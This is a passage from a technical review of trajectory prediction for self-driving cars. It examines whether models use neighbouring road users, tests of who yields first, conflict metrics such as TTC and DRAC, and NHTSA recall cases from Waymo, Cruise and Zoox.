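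Their comparison of training runs is stronger evidence of a problem. Within one trained QEANet, a given neighbour tended to have the same effect, helpful or harmful, each time the model made its predictions. But five copies that differed only in their training seeds disagreed about which neighbours helped about as much as they would by chance. If each copy had an independent 50% chance of benefiting from a given neighbour, all five would benefit from only about 3% of neighbours. Influence between drivers depends on the scene, not the training seed, so copies that had learned to recognise it should agree far more often.

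MTR did little better against the labels from Roelofs and colleagues. The road users labelled influential were only slightly more likely than chance to improve its predictions.

The deletion test was more encouraging. Deleting irrelevant road users changed the error of MTR by 12.7% and of EDA by 17.0%, while deleting influential ones changed it by 61.7% and 72.7%. The two kinds of deletion had nearly the same effect in the 2022 models, so the newer models seem to separate the groups better. The exact percentages depend on the set-up. *Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues, 2024) ran the same test on MTR and measured changes of 21.5% and 19.5% in two versions.

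Ahmadi and colleagues also tried to make predictions less sensitive to irrelevant road users. Their model uses a separate network to estimate which road users influence which others, and reduces the attention weights of the rest. During training, it replaces part of the blocked information with random noise and penalises the model for keeping too many links. Deleting irrelevant road users then changed the error by only 9.9% and 9.4%.

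This robustness came with a higher ordinary error, 0.389 m for the version that predicts only the recording car against 0.339 m for MTR. That version also kept only 4% of the possible links, although the labellers had considered 13% of road users influential. Ahmadi and colleagues warn that a model that ignored every neighbour would score 100% for robustness. With 20% of the links kept, the change was 16.0% and the error 0.362 m, a more balanced result.

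Their network also agreed poorly with the labellers, scoring 0.373 on the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing would score about 0.13 if 13% of road users are influential. On roads in INTERACTION that the model had not trained on, its average error was 0.39 m, compared with 0.42 m for MTR, but the two models had the same final error. This is only weak evidence that ignoring irrelevant neighbours helps a model in new places.

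Jost and colleagues tried a milder remedy, a training penalty that limits how much information about the neighbours reaches the rest of the model beyond what the target's own track already shows. The penalty reduced the change after deleting irrelevant neighbours from 12.7% to 11.6% for MTR and from 17.0% to 14.8% for EDA, and both models became slightly more accurate. However, it increased the average errors of LAformer and BeTop, and copies of MTR trained with different seeds still differed in which neighbours helped.

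In pedestrian prediction, *Socialality Anchors* (2026) describes a related intervention on a model that divides neighbours into companions of the target and others. Forcing all neighbours into one group raised the average error by 15.5% compared with no grouping. In one example, the predicted path almost reversed to approach a person whom the researchers had assigned to the target's group. The group labels clearly affect the output, whereas Makansi and colleagues could not show that neighbours affected the output of the older pedestrian models.

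### Attention weights as a measure of interaction

Attention models assign a weight to every neighbour, and these weights can seem to measure interaction well enough to make deletion tests unnecessary. Schmidt, Jordan and colleagues (2022) made the most careful case for this view in *CRAT-Pred*. Their model passes messages between all vehicles in two graph layers, using relative position as an edge feature, then applies an attention layer.

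One test used a trained model's attention weights to reduce each Argoverse scene, keeping only the 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 vehicles with the highest weights. A different predictor, LaneGCN, was then trained on the reduced scenes. Using a separate model was a good choice, because the original model would naturally do well with the vehicles it had given most weight. For comparison, LaneGCN was also trained on scenes that kept the same number of vehicles, but the closest ones.

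LaneGCN was more accurate at every number of vehicles when the vehicles were chosen by attention weight. With 5, 7 or 9 vehicles, its displacement errors were lower than with the full scenes, which averaged more than 15 vehicles. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that attention weights represent a measurable interaction score.

The experiment shows that the weights help to identify vehicles that are useful for prediction, but not that those vehicles interact with the target. In one example, the attention-based choice includes a vehicle that later takes the same route as the target, while the distance-based choice leaves it out. That vehicle would help to predict the target's path even if the target's driver never reacted to it. Distance is also a weak baseline, and selecting vehicles by lane, as Huang and colleagues do, would have been a harder test.

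The attention weights are also hard to interpret because the attention layer comes after two rounds of message passing, when each vehicle's vector already contains information from all the others. A high weight on one vehicle may partly reflect information from another.

A large attention weight also does not always mean a large contribution, because the layer multiplies each weight by the neighbour's value vector. A neighbour with a weight of 0.7 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.07 to the sum, while one with a weight of 0.3 and a value of 2 adds 0.6. As Jost and colleagues point out, Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that attention weights often do not correlate with other measures of an input's importance.

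Researchers can check this for a given model by removing the inputs with the highest weights. *CVTA* (2026) reports such a test on a model for medical records. Masking the three variables with the most attention and rescaling the other weights raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, with a very narrow confidence interval, so those variables affected the predictions. The test is more informative if researchers also mask low-weight inputs for comparison, since removing almost any input can raise the error.

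How well attention weights show which neighbours a model uses may depend on how the model was trained. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) compares ways of explaining graph networks that coordinate several agents. Attention gave the most faithful explanations when training included a penalty that concentrates the weights on a few neighbours. Without the penalty, GNNExplainer, a separate method for finding the links that matter most, did better. Schmidt and colleagues trained their model on prediction error alone, which matches the case where attention did worse.

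Researchers still use attention weights in this way. *TPK* (2025) treats the scores in the last encoder layer as an interpretable measure of each road user's relevance, and multiplies them by a separate estimate of how important each interaction is. This should make the weights look more sensible to a person, but only because the estimate is built into them. Showing that the predictions depend on the neighbours with the highest weights would still require a deletion test.

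## Tests on collisions, conflicts and who goes first

A car heading east and a car heading north approach the same crossing point, both at 10 m/s. The eastbound car has 30 m to go and the northbound car 40 m, so the eastbound car passes first, by 1 second. One model predicts that both cars will travel at 11.5 m/s. Another predicts 8.5 m/s for the eastbound car and 11.5 m/s for the northbound one. Both models have the same displacement error for each car at every moment, reaching 6 m after 4 seconds. In the first prediction, the eastbound car still passes first, by 0.87 seconds. In the second, the cars reach the crossing point 0.05 seconds apart and collide.

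The collision comes from combining two separate predictions, which also affected Su and colleagues' overlap rates. Joint prediction instead estimates one probability distribution over the combined futures of several road users. Suppose the eastbound car has a 60% chance of going first and the northbound car 40%. Multiplying separate predictions gives a 24% chance that both go and a 24% chance that both wait, although one nearly always goes first. A joint predictor can assign 60% to the eastbound car going first, 40% to the northbound car going first, and 0% to both going or both waiting.

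The scoring also changes. A joint predictor submits several versions of the whole scene, and joint minADE is the error of the best version. The score can no longer combine the best path for one car from one version with the best path for the other car from a different version.

### Predicting who goes first

Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025), in *Mode Collapse Happens*, tested directly whether joint predictors get the order of passing right. They call each possible order an interaction mode, and they identify it from the line that joins the two cars. If $\theta_i$ is the direction of that line at time step $i$, the total turn is

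$$\Delta\theta = \sum_{i}\left(\theta_{i+1} - \theta_i\right)$$

In the crossing example, the line from the northbound car to the eastbound car starts at 127°, measured anticlockwise from east. The angle falls to 90° when the eastbound car reaches the crossing point and to 0° a second later, when the northbound car gets there, so the line turns clockwise. If the northbound car went first, the line would turn anticlockwise. The sign of $\Delta\theta$ therefore shows which car goes first, even when the predicted positions are several metres off.

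Most pairs of vehicles never have to settle who goes first. Hugenholtz and colleagues searched nuScenes for pairs that start on separate paths and move onto a shared one within 6 seconds of each other, which excludes cars already following one another. Only 351 of 16,756 pairs (2.1%) qualified, and 41 of those were in the validation set on which they tested the models.

They then worked out which orders were still possible at each moment. Keeping both cars on their recorded paths, they simulated one speeding up while the other braked, then the reverse, and rejected any combination that ended in a collision. Scoring stops at the last moment when both orders are possible. The simulated cars accelerate and brake at no more than 1.47 m/s², a limit based on comfort. A car at 10 m/s needs 34 m to stop at that rate but only about 6 m at 8 m/s², so a real driver can still change the order after the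 test treats it as settled.

In this test, mode collapse means that a feasible order appears in none of the model's predicted futures. The main comparison was between three models.

- AgentFormer is a transformer that predicts five joint futures.
- The constant-velocity baseline predicts a single future.
- An "oracle" knows the path each vehicle will take but not its speed along it. It tries combinations of steady speed, braking and accelerating, drops those that collide, and keeps the five with the highest average speed.

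The table gives results for 6-second predictions. The first three columns are percentages of the time steps scored, and the next two are numbers of pairs out of 41.

| Model | Most probable future has the right order | Any future has the right order | Mode collapse | Right from the start | Wrong until the last moment | Joint minADE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 74.0% | 89.3% | 69.8% | 23 | 4 | 2.86 |
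| Constant velocity | 80.6% | 80.6% | 100% | 32 | 1 | 3.64 |
| Oracle | 86.0% | 100% | 18.6% | 30 | 0 | 3.56 |

AgentFormer missed a feasible order in about 70% of time steps. This is less serious than it sounds, because the test counts an order as feasible even when one driver is already clearly giving way. The collapse rate also rose as the moment of commitment approached, when the alternative had usually become unlikely. A more serious failure is that in four pairs, the model's most probable future had the wrong order right up to the end. In two of those pairs, none of its five futures had the right order.

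The constant-velocity model predicted the right order from the start in more pairs than any other model, although the oracle was right in more time steps. In most encounters, the order evidently follows from the present speeds and distances, as it does in the crossing example. Information about neighbours may still be useful, because AgentFormer differs from the baseline in every respect and its mistakes could come from how it predicts a vehicle's own speed. A version of AgentFormer trained without neighbours would have separated the effect of neighbour information from that of own-speed prediction, but Hugenholtz and colleagues used the published weights.

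The oracle's most probable future was slightly more accurate than AgentFormer's, with an average error of 3.84 m against 3.88 m. It was clearly worse only on the best-of-five errors, where its deliberately spread-out futures were a handicap. Those errors cover every vehicle in the validation set, while the order scores cover the 41 pairs, so the two rankings come from different cases.

With 41 pairs, each pair accounts for 2.4 percentage points, and the oracle trails constant velocity at the start by two pairs. Only six pairs had both vehicles on record for the full 6 seconds beforehand, because the car that recorded nuScenes could detect only what was near it. Drone recordings of junctions would allow a much larger test.

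### Telling the model which vehicles are linked

If models often fail to work out the order for themselves, one remedy is to build it into the graph. Mészáros, Alonso-Mora and Kober (2025), in *Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions*, compared several ways of doing this inside one joint predictor. Their model splits the joint distribution into a chain of smaller ones:

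$$p(Y \mid C) = \prod_{a} p\left(y_a \mid Y_{P(a)},\, C\right)$$

Here $y_a$ is the future of road user $a$, $C$ is the context, and $P(a)$ is the set of road users with an edge into $a$. If the eastbound car has an edge to the northbound one, the model predicts the eastbound car's future first, then the northbound car's future given that result.

The versions differ only in how they choose the edges.

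- In the independent version there are no edges. The same graph also carries information between the past tracks, so this is a proper baseline without interactions.
- The learned version leaves the network to find useful edges during training.
- The distance version links road users that are close together, with the edge pointing to the one that has the other nearer the centre of its view.
- The crossing version trains a classifier on recorded futures to predict whether two paths will cross and who will get there first.
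- The hypothetical crossing version also counts pairs that would have crossed if neither had slowed down, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb for a car to pass.

Mészáros and colleagues trained every version with five random seeds. The table gives the joint minADE in metres for the best of six predictions, with the standard deviation over the seeds. For rounD they trained on two of the three roundabout locations and tested on the third.

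| Test data | Independent | Learned | Distance | Crossing | Hypothetical crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 2.21 ± 0.05 | 4.48 ± 4.56 | 5.74 ± 7.06 | 2.21 ± 0.10 | 2.18 ± 0.02 |
| INTERACTION | 0.66 ± 0.06 | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.70 ± 0.10 | 0.74 ± 0.11 | 0.68 ± 0.05 |
| nuScenes | 4.43 ± 0.11 | 5.48 ± 2.16 | 5.79 ± 2.92 | 4.31 ± 0.10 | 4.28 ± 0.09 |
| rounD, location 0 | 6.33 ± 0.43 | 7.23 ± 2.54 | 5.91 ± 0.23 | 5.89 ± 0.46 | 5.67 ± 0.30 |
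| rounD, location 1 | 3.59 ± 0.23 | 4.30 ± 1.96 | 3.30 ± 0.23 | 3.48 ± 0.15 | 3.54 ± 0.24 |
| rounD, location 2 | 3.37 ± 0.13 | 3.44 ± 0.34 | 3.41 ± 0.11 | 3.55 ± 0.21 | 3.56 ± 0.13 |

In every test, the learned edges did worse on average than no edges. The large standard deviations suggest that some training runs failed outright. Explicit edges helped in some places, with hypothetical crossings lowering the error by 3% on nuScenes and by 10% at rounD's location 0. The independent version had the lowest error at rounD's location 2 and even on INTERACTION.

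This is weaker support for modelling interactions than the 2018 results on NGSIM, and the model may be part of the reason. On nuScenes, the joint predictor AutoBots had an error of 3.43 m, well below that of any version here. A stronger network might make better use of the same edges.

Reversing the edges, so that the car that passes second comes first in the chain, usually made little difference, but at Location 0 it raised the error by 9% to 10%. Either direction can describe the same joint distribution, since $P(A,B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(B)\,P(A \mid B)$.

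Location 0 is also the test with little training data, with 971 examples against more than 11,000 for each of the others. Mészáros and colleagues take the result there as a sign that a well-chosen rule can guide learning when data are scarce. This is plausible, because a network with few examples has less chance to learn that crossing paths matter. But the same split also changes which roundabout the models are tested on, so the gain could come from its layout. Negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was worse at location 0 with hypothetical crossings (−4) than with the independent version (−53). So the closest of the six predictions improved while the distribution as a whole fitted worse, which matters to a planner that weighs risks by their probability.

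Mészáros and colleagues measured distance and likelihood but not how often the predicted futures collided, so the safety benefit of the edges remains unmeasured.

### Time to collision and required deceleration

Traffic engineers have long measured danger without waiting for crashes, through surrogate safety measures. Two of the most common apply to the car-following example, with a gap $d$ of 20 m and a closing speed $\Delta v$ of 5 m/s:

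$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{\Delta v} = \frac{20}{5} = 4\ \text{s}, \qquad \text{DRAC} = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2d} = \frac{25}{40} = 0.625\ \text{m/s}^2$$

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until the cars touch if neither changes speed or direction. The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is the smallest steady braking that would bring the closing speed to zero before the gap closes. Post-encroachment time (PET), which suits crossing paths, is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. For the two cars at the crossing, it is a little under 1 second.

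Researchers compare these values with thresholds, often 1.5 seconds for TTC and about 3.4 m/s² for DRAC. The car-following example is far from both. If the rear driver kept the same speed, it would take 2.5 seconds for TTC to fall below its threshold and 3.3 seconds for DRAC to exceed its own. If the driver brakes gently at 1.25 m/s², as before, TTC never drops below 4 seconds.

A model that ignores the vehicle ahead can predict a dangerous conflict where there was none. A low time-to-collision (TTC) on a predicted path may therefore reflect real danger or just a bad prediction. To tell which, one has to compute TTC on the recorded paths too.

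*Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* illustrates the difficulty. Its model was pre-trained on the raw NGSIM tracks, then trained further on drone recordings of a merging area in Nanjing. The final test used a second recording from that area, of 1,420 vehicles in free-flowing traffic. The errors below are in metres. The other columns give the percentage of predictions in which any pair of vehicles comes within 2 m, has a TTC below 1.5 seconds, or needs more than 3.4 m/s² of braking.

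| Horizon and training | Average error | Collision | TTC violation | DRAC violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s, NGSIM only | 4.13 | 95.3% | 64.4% | 32.0% |
| 1 s, with drone data | 0.87 | 95.0% | 56.7% | 32.4% |
| 3 s, NGSIM only | 10.78 | 97.1% | 86.5% | 61.6% |
| 3 s, with drone data | 2.52 | 96.8% | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| 5 s, NGSIM only | 17.41 | 97.5% | 92.4% | 73.3% |
| 5 s, with drone data | 5.03 | 97.0% | 84.8% | 72.6% |

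A collision rate of 95% of scenes is far too high for real traffic. The definition may explain much of the figure, because a scene counts as a collision if any two vehicles in it come too close. A scene with 30 vehicles has 435 pairs, so if each pair independently had a 0.7% chance of being falsely counted as a collision, the rate would be 95%. Su and colleagues instead scored each vehicle's path and found overlap rates of 1% to 3%.

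The paper attributes the high violation rates largely to merging, where drivers accept narrow gaps. Without the rates for the recorded paths, readers cannot separate the effect of the traffic from that of the model. Better training cut the average error at 1 second by 79% but left the collision rate almost unchanged. The paper describes the DRAC rate at 1 second as lower after the drone training, but the rate rose slightly.

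Above all, the test has no baseline; the author notes that it omits constant velocity, an LSTM without neighbours and Social LSTM. The results show that the drone data helped, but not whether the graph did. The author also designed a training penalty for predicted paths with a TTC below 3 seconds, but switched it off because computing it for all pairs without a graphics card was too slow.

### Graph models that classify conflicts

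Some graph models estimate whether a scene contains a conflict without first predicting paths. For *HERMES*, Islam and Das (2026) filmed a signalised junction in San Marcos, Texas, for almost ten hours and cut the tracks into 109,028 sequences of eight frames. Their model links vehicles and pedestrians in a graph, with separate attention layers for vehicle–vehicle, vehicle–pedestrian and pedestrian–pedestrian edges. The attention scores depend on the distance, relative speed, DRAC and difference in heading stored on each edge.

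A sequence counts as a conflict if, in any frame, two vehicles are within 5 m of each other and have a time to collision (TTC) below 3 seconds. For a vehicle and a pedestrian, the distance limit is 3 m. By this rule, 18.9% of the sequences are conflicts.

The main score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the model rates a random conflict sequence as riskier than a random safe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. HERMES scored 0.990, compared with 0.974 for a transformer and 0.957 for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. With the alarm set to go off in 5% of safe sequences, HERMES detected 95.7% of the conflicts, the transformer 81.0% and XGBoost 61.5%.

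These margins are large, but the task is easier than forecasting conflicts. The labels come from the same eight frames that the model receives, so the model only has to recognise a conflict that is already happening. Islam and Das left TTC out of the inputs to avoid leaking the labels. The model can still calculate it, though, because every edge carries both relative speed and DRAC, and TTC is the relative speed divided by twice the DRAC. In the car-following example, that gives 5 / (2 × 0.625) = 4 seconds. Islam and Das acknowledge that distance and relative speed are part of the labelling rule. The score therefore largely measures how well a network can relearn a short formula from the quantities in it.

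The formula also marks some harmless traffic as conflict, because it divides the distance between two vehicles by their full relative speed, whatever the direction of the relative movement. Suppose a car travelling 5 m/s faster than another overtakes it in a lane 3.5 m to the side. When the faster car is 3 m short of drawing level, the cars are 4.6 m apart and the formula gives a TTC of 0.9 seconds. Both conditions are met, although the cars are on parallel paths and will not touch.

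Islam and Das did test versions without interactions, using a simpler form of the model and a fixed, short training run. The complete simpler model had an AUC of 0.962. Removing the graph layers and averaging the vehicles' own features lowered it to 0.889, while deleting only the edges lowered it to 0.954. The second comparison is closer to those made for trajectory prediction because the two networks are nearly the same size, and in it the edges added less than 0.01 to the AUC. At the 5% false-alarm setting, the version without edges detected 73.3% of conflicts and the complete one 75.1%. They did not run the same test on the full HERMES model, which has a second graph layer and updates its edges.

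Without further training, HERMES had an AUC of 0.975 at a similar junction in Coldwater, Michigan. That is a good result for a new site, though the labels there come from the same formula, which works the same way at any junction.

*HIA-GAT* (Malazizi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to the NGSIM motorways and separated two kinds of conflict. A frame has a rear-end conflict if any follower's TTC is below a threshold of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. It has a lane-change conflict if the time between one vehicle leaving a space and another moving into it is below a threshold of 1 to 2 seconds. The model, also a graph attention network, uses separate layers for messages within a lane and messages between adjacent lanes. A learned gate then combines the two for each vehicle.

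The AUC figures below are averages over the three thresholds for each kind of conflict.

| Model | Rear-end, I-80 | Rear-end, US-101 | Lane change, I-80 | Lane change, US-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.786 | 0.805 | 0.741 | 0.772 |
| Random forest | 0.901 | 0.940 | 0.715 | 0.745 |
| Graph convolution | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.764 | 0.773 |
| GraphSAGE (graph, no edge features) | 0.814 | 0.844 | 0.810 | 0.865 |
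| HIA-GAT | 0.868 | 0.858 | 0.805 | 0.873 |

The graph models were better at lane-change conflicts, where the best of them beat logistic regression by 0.06 to 0.10. For rear-end conflicts, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, beat every graph model. Malazizi and colleagues attribute this to the information that remains after averaging. A rear-end conflict shows up in the smallest gap or highest closing speed in the frame, while a lane-change conflict depends on which two vehicles are involved. The explanation is reasonable, but plain graph convolution was no better than logistic regression on US-101, so using a graph is not enough by itself.

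All of these models receive interaction information, including the random forest and logistic regression, which receive summary statistics of the closing speeds and distances between vehicles. The comparison therefore tests whether keeping each pair of vehicles separate helps, but it does not measure how a model without information about neighbours would perform.

The scores are uncertain for two reasons. First, Malazizi and colleagues drew their training and test sets by stratified sampling, apparently from individual frames. NGSIM frames are 0.1 seconds apart, so a test frame may have a near-copy in the training set. Islam and Das avoided this by keeping whole video segments together. Second, NGSIM contains the spacing errors described earlier. On I-80, 55% of frames have at least one pair of vehicles with a TTC below 1.5 seconds. The average frame has about 154 vehicles, so a few wrongly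 placed cars would be enough to create many of these conflicts.

### When a planner responds

All of these tests are open-loop, meaning that researchers compare a model's predictions with a recording, and the predictions don't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, a planner uses the predictions to drive a simulated car, and the model then predicts again from the new situation.

Some prediction errors are harmless, and others can be corrected in time. In Hugenholtz and colleagues' test, when AgentFormer first predicted the wrong order and then corrected it, it did so on average 1.9 seconds before it was too late to yield comfortably. A planner that updates ten times a second would have about 19 chances to adjust in that time. In the four pairs where the prediction stayed wrong to the end, the planner would have had no chance to adjust, and the car might have had to brake hard or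 might have wrongly assumed that it had priority.

Predictions that keep changing can also do harm. In one nuScenes scene, AgentFormer's most probable future switched to the wrong order and back to the right one within 1.5 seconds. A planner that followed each switch would brake and then release the brake unnecessarily. Hugenholtz and colleagues cite earlier closed-loop work in which the consistency of predictions over time was important to how well the planner drove. Neither displacement error nor the mode-collapse rate measures this consistency. On their own measure, AgentFormer was consistent in 92.7% of pairs.

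In the clearest closed-loop evidence on accuracy itself, Da and colleagues found a weak relation between a predictor's average error and how well the car drove. This implies that reducing displacement error by modelling neighbours does not automatically improve driving, although modelling them could still help in the rare dangerous moments that an average hides.

Closed-loop results also depend on how the simulated neighbours behave. The simplest simulators replay the recorded tracks. Suppose the self-driving car is in the left lane, and the rear car from the car-following example may pull out in front of it to pass the slow leader. If the self-driving car speeds up and closes the gap, a real driver would probably stay behind the leader. A replayed driver pulls out anyway, and the simulator records a collision that would probably not have happened on the road. Neighbours that follow a rule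 such as the Intelligent Driver Model do react, but only as the rule allows. A predictor trained on human driving may then look worse than it is.

The decisive experiment would train one predictor with neighbours and an otherwise identical one without, connect both to the same planner, and compare collisions in simulated traffic that reacts to the planner's vehicle. Hugenholtz and colleagues and Mészáros and colleagues worked from recordings, without a planner, and the three conflict-scoring models were tested the same way. Hugenholtz and colleagues say that a closed-loop test is needed to judge how failing to predict who goes first affects safety.

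### From conflicts to crashes

Conflicts are useful because they are common. Police may record only a handful of crashes at a junction in a year, while Islam and Das counted roughly 5,100 conflicts among 33,221 pairs of road users in less than a day of video. But nearly all such conflicts end without contact, so a model could become much better at recognising them and still be no better at recognising the very few that turn into crashes.

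There is evidence for the link between conflicts and crashes when researchers measure conflicts in real traffic. The merge-zone paper describes a study of ten intersections in Shanghai that estimated yearly crash numbers from conflicts in simulated traffic. The estimates were accurate only after the researchers had thoroughly calibrated the simulated drivers against traffic flow and safety data. That work supports using recorded or carefully simulated conflicts to compare junctions, but it does not support using conflicts between predicted paths, most of which may never have happened.

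TTC also assumes that nobody reacts. It can raise a false alarm when a driver is already braking or turning away, and miss a danger that begins with a sudden change of course. Islam and Das cite a 2024 analysis of vehicle tracks from just before crashes, in which TTC became a worse predictor at horizons beyond about 2 seconds. Nobody can calculate PET until the second road user has arrived, so it is a tool for reviewing encounters afterwards.

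A more direct approach is to test predictors on recordings that contain crashes. *From Cues to Horizons* (Ning, Bian and colleagues, 2026) does so with SHRP2, a collection of everyday driving that includes safe trips, near-crashes and crashes. Its model estimates the risk between two vehicles from how close they would come, and how soon, if both kept their velocity. The two cars at the crossing would be closest after 3.5 seconds, at 7.1 m apart. The centres of the car-following pair would meet after 4.9 seconds. Because the times are similar, the smaller distance gives the car-following pair a much higher risk. The model learns the scales that convert these distances and times into a risk, and it repeats the calculation for several seconds ahead along different paths the target vehicle might take.

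On SHRP2, the final error of the model's best path at 5 seconds was 29.1% lower than the best competing model's. On highD, the RMSE at 5 seconds was 25.0% lower. The SHRP2 result is more relevant to safety than any average over ordinary traffic. However, the 29.1% figure compares complete models, so it does not isolate how much the neighbours or the risk estimate contributed. Like minADE, it also ignores the probability that the model gave to its best path.

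## Prediction failures in vehicles on public roads

Driverless cars on public roads have mispredicted other road users, and some of those errors ended in crashes. In the United States, companies report safety defects in their vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) as recalls. For a driverless car, a recall usually means a software update, which the company has often installed before it files the report. The reports describe single events in far more detail than test-set averages do, but the companies write them and disclose little about the software.

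### A pickup truck under tow

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along the shared centre turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup was at an angle and stuck out into the travel lane to the right. A car from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and caused no injuries.

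According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software mispredicted the pickup's motion, an error it could make when a towed vehicle stayed at an angle to the towing vehicle and did not follow in its track. Waymo does not state which path the software predicted. Its public explanation, which ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reprinted, was a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles, so the predictor may have relied on the direction the pickup was pointing, since vehicles normally move along their own axis. If the pickup was at 20° to the road and moving at 10 m/s, a prediction along its axis would put it 3.4 m to the left after 1 second, out of the Waymo car's lane and behind the tow truck.

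The arrangement was irregular: the pickup and the tow truck were linked and moved together, with the pickup lying across two lanes. But the case is only limited evidence for modelling neighbours, because the constant-velocity baseline would probably have predicted the pickup's path correctly from its own track, which ran straight down the road. The link to the tow truck would have mattered more if the tow truck had braked or turned.

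Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024 but did not disclose what the update changed. The second crash also points to the risk, in any fleet, that cars with the same software will make the same mistake in the same situation.

### An articulated bus

On 23 March 2023, a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, drove into the back of an articulated San Francisco city bus, whose front and rear sections could bend relative to each other. The bus had pulled out of a stop ahead of the car, and as it moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one from the car's sensors. Then the bus slowed down. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software predicted the rear section's motion as if the hidden front section were still moving forward, so the car began to brake too late. Reuters' *GM's Cruise recalls 300 self-driving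 vehicles to update software after bus crash* (2023) reported moderate damage to the car and no injuries.

Cruise gives no speeds, but an example shows how much a short delay matters. Suppose the car is 8 m behind the bus and both are travelling at 8 m/s when the bus starts to brake at 2 m/s². If the car responds at once, it can avoid a collision by braking at 1.3 m/s². After a delay of 2 seconds it needs 4 m/s², and after 2.5 seconds about 9 m/s², which is close to the limit for a car on a dry road.

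The error here arose because the software did account for the link between the two sections. The rear section was in view and slowing, so a model that used only that section's track might well have predicted the slowdown. Anderson and colleagues treated hidden vehicles in much the same way, filling in their positions by assuming constant velocity, and information about neighbours then improved predictions less in their tests. A model that relies on neighbours needs some way to detect when its information about one of them is out of date.

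Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023, about ten weeks before the crash. It updated all 300 cars on 25 March and reported that the same scenario would not recur. It did not report how the new software treated a hidden front section.

### An unprotected left turn

On 3 June 2022, a Cruise car in San Francisco was making an unprotected left turn, across oncoming traffic that had no red light. A car was approaching from the other direction at about 40 mph (64 km/h) in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph (40 km/h). According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard, and the Cruise car stopped partway through its turn. The other car then left the turn lane, went straight on and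 hit the Cruise car's right rear. NBC San Diego reported minor injuries.

Both were ordinary cars, and the difficulty was that each car's path depended on the other's. Stopping was the right response only if the other car turned instead of going straight.

Cruise argues that the other car's position in the turn lane reasonably indicated a right turn, and the police found that car's driver most at fault. However, the car's speed was evidence against a turn. A right turn at a city corner has a radius of perhaps 10 m, and taking it at 64 km/h would need a sideways acceleration of 32 m/s², more than three times what ordinary tyres can supply. The driver would have had to brake hard first, and Cruise does not give the car's distance from the corner, which determines whether there was still room to do so. Any predictor that ties vehicles closely to lanes, as Park and colleagues' does, can make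 the same error when a driver ignores the markings.

Cruise first disabled unprotected left turns across its fleet and reduced the area where the cars operated. On 6 July 2022 it updated all 80 cars with software that improved prediction, including in conditions like these. Cruise determined that the new version would have taken a different path and avoided the crash.

Road data could hardly have confirmed this. Cruise counted one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. With a single event, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 4.9 million turns to one in 22,000. If the old software's true rate was one in 123,560, the fleet would have needed about 370,000 more turns without such a crash to show an improvement at the 5% significance level.

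### Who yields to whom

Two recalls in 2025 also involved a vehicle whose next move depended on who would give way.

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas approached a car edging out of a driveway. According to the company's account, reported by Carrier Management (2025), the robotaxi predicted that the car would keep moving forward, so it slowed and steered right. The car instead stopped in the shoulder lane to let the robotaxi pass, and the robotaxi braked hard but hit it. No one was injured.

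Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the fault as an "inaccurately confident prediction" that another car would enter the robotaxi's lane. A metric that scores only the best of several predicted trajectories would not penalise this error if any of them had the car stopping. Zoox found by simulation that the fault arose only above 40 mph, likely because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, which leaves a fast car less room to recover from a wrong prediction. Zoox updated all 270 vehicles by 17 April.

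The other driver was yielding to the robotaxi, so the predictor had missed its own vehicle's influence on that driver. Open-loop tests seldom reveal this kind of error.

The second recall concerned school buses. US drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing, but from September 2025 some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a software release that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. The software includes features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and after the change it sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus and made it drive on.

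The positions and speeds were not unusual here. The relation between the two vehicles came from a traffic rule, which depended on the bus's lights and stop arm. In November 2025, Waymo updated 3,067 vehicles so that they no longer prioritised moving out of a bus's way over waiting for it. The update corrected the decision that followed from the prediction, and Waymo does not state whether it also changed the predictor. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy works, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Some of these incidents may therefore have had a cause other than the change in prediction.

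### Motorcycles and false alarms

A predictor can also cause a crash by predicting a collision that was not going to happen. On 28 April 2024 in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox test vehicle and crossed from the left to the right side of its lane. According to Zoox, the software incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard, and the motorcycle ran into the back of the vehicle. Four days earlier in Las Vegas, another Zoox vehicle braked too hard for a cyclist alongside it, and a motorcycle accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit the vehicle from behind.

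NHTSA (2025) concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, the closing summary of its investigation, that hard braking by Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused injuries. Zoox finished updating its vehicles in November 2024.

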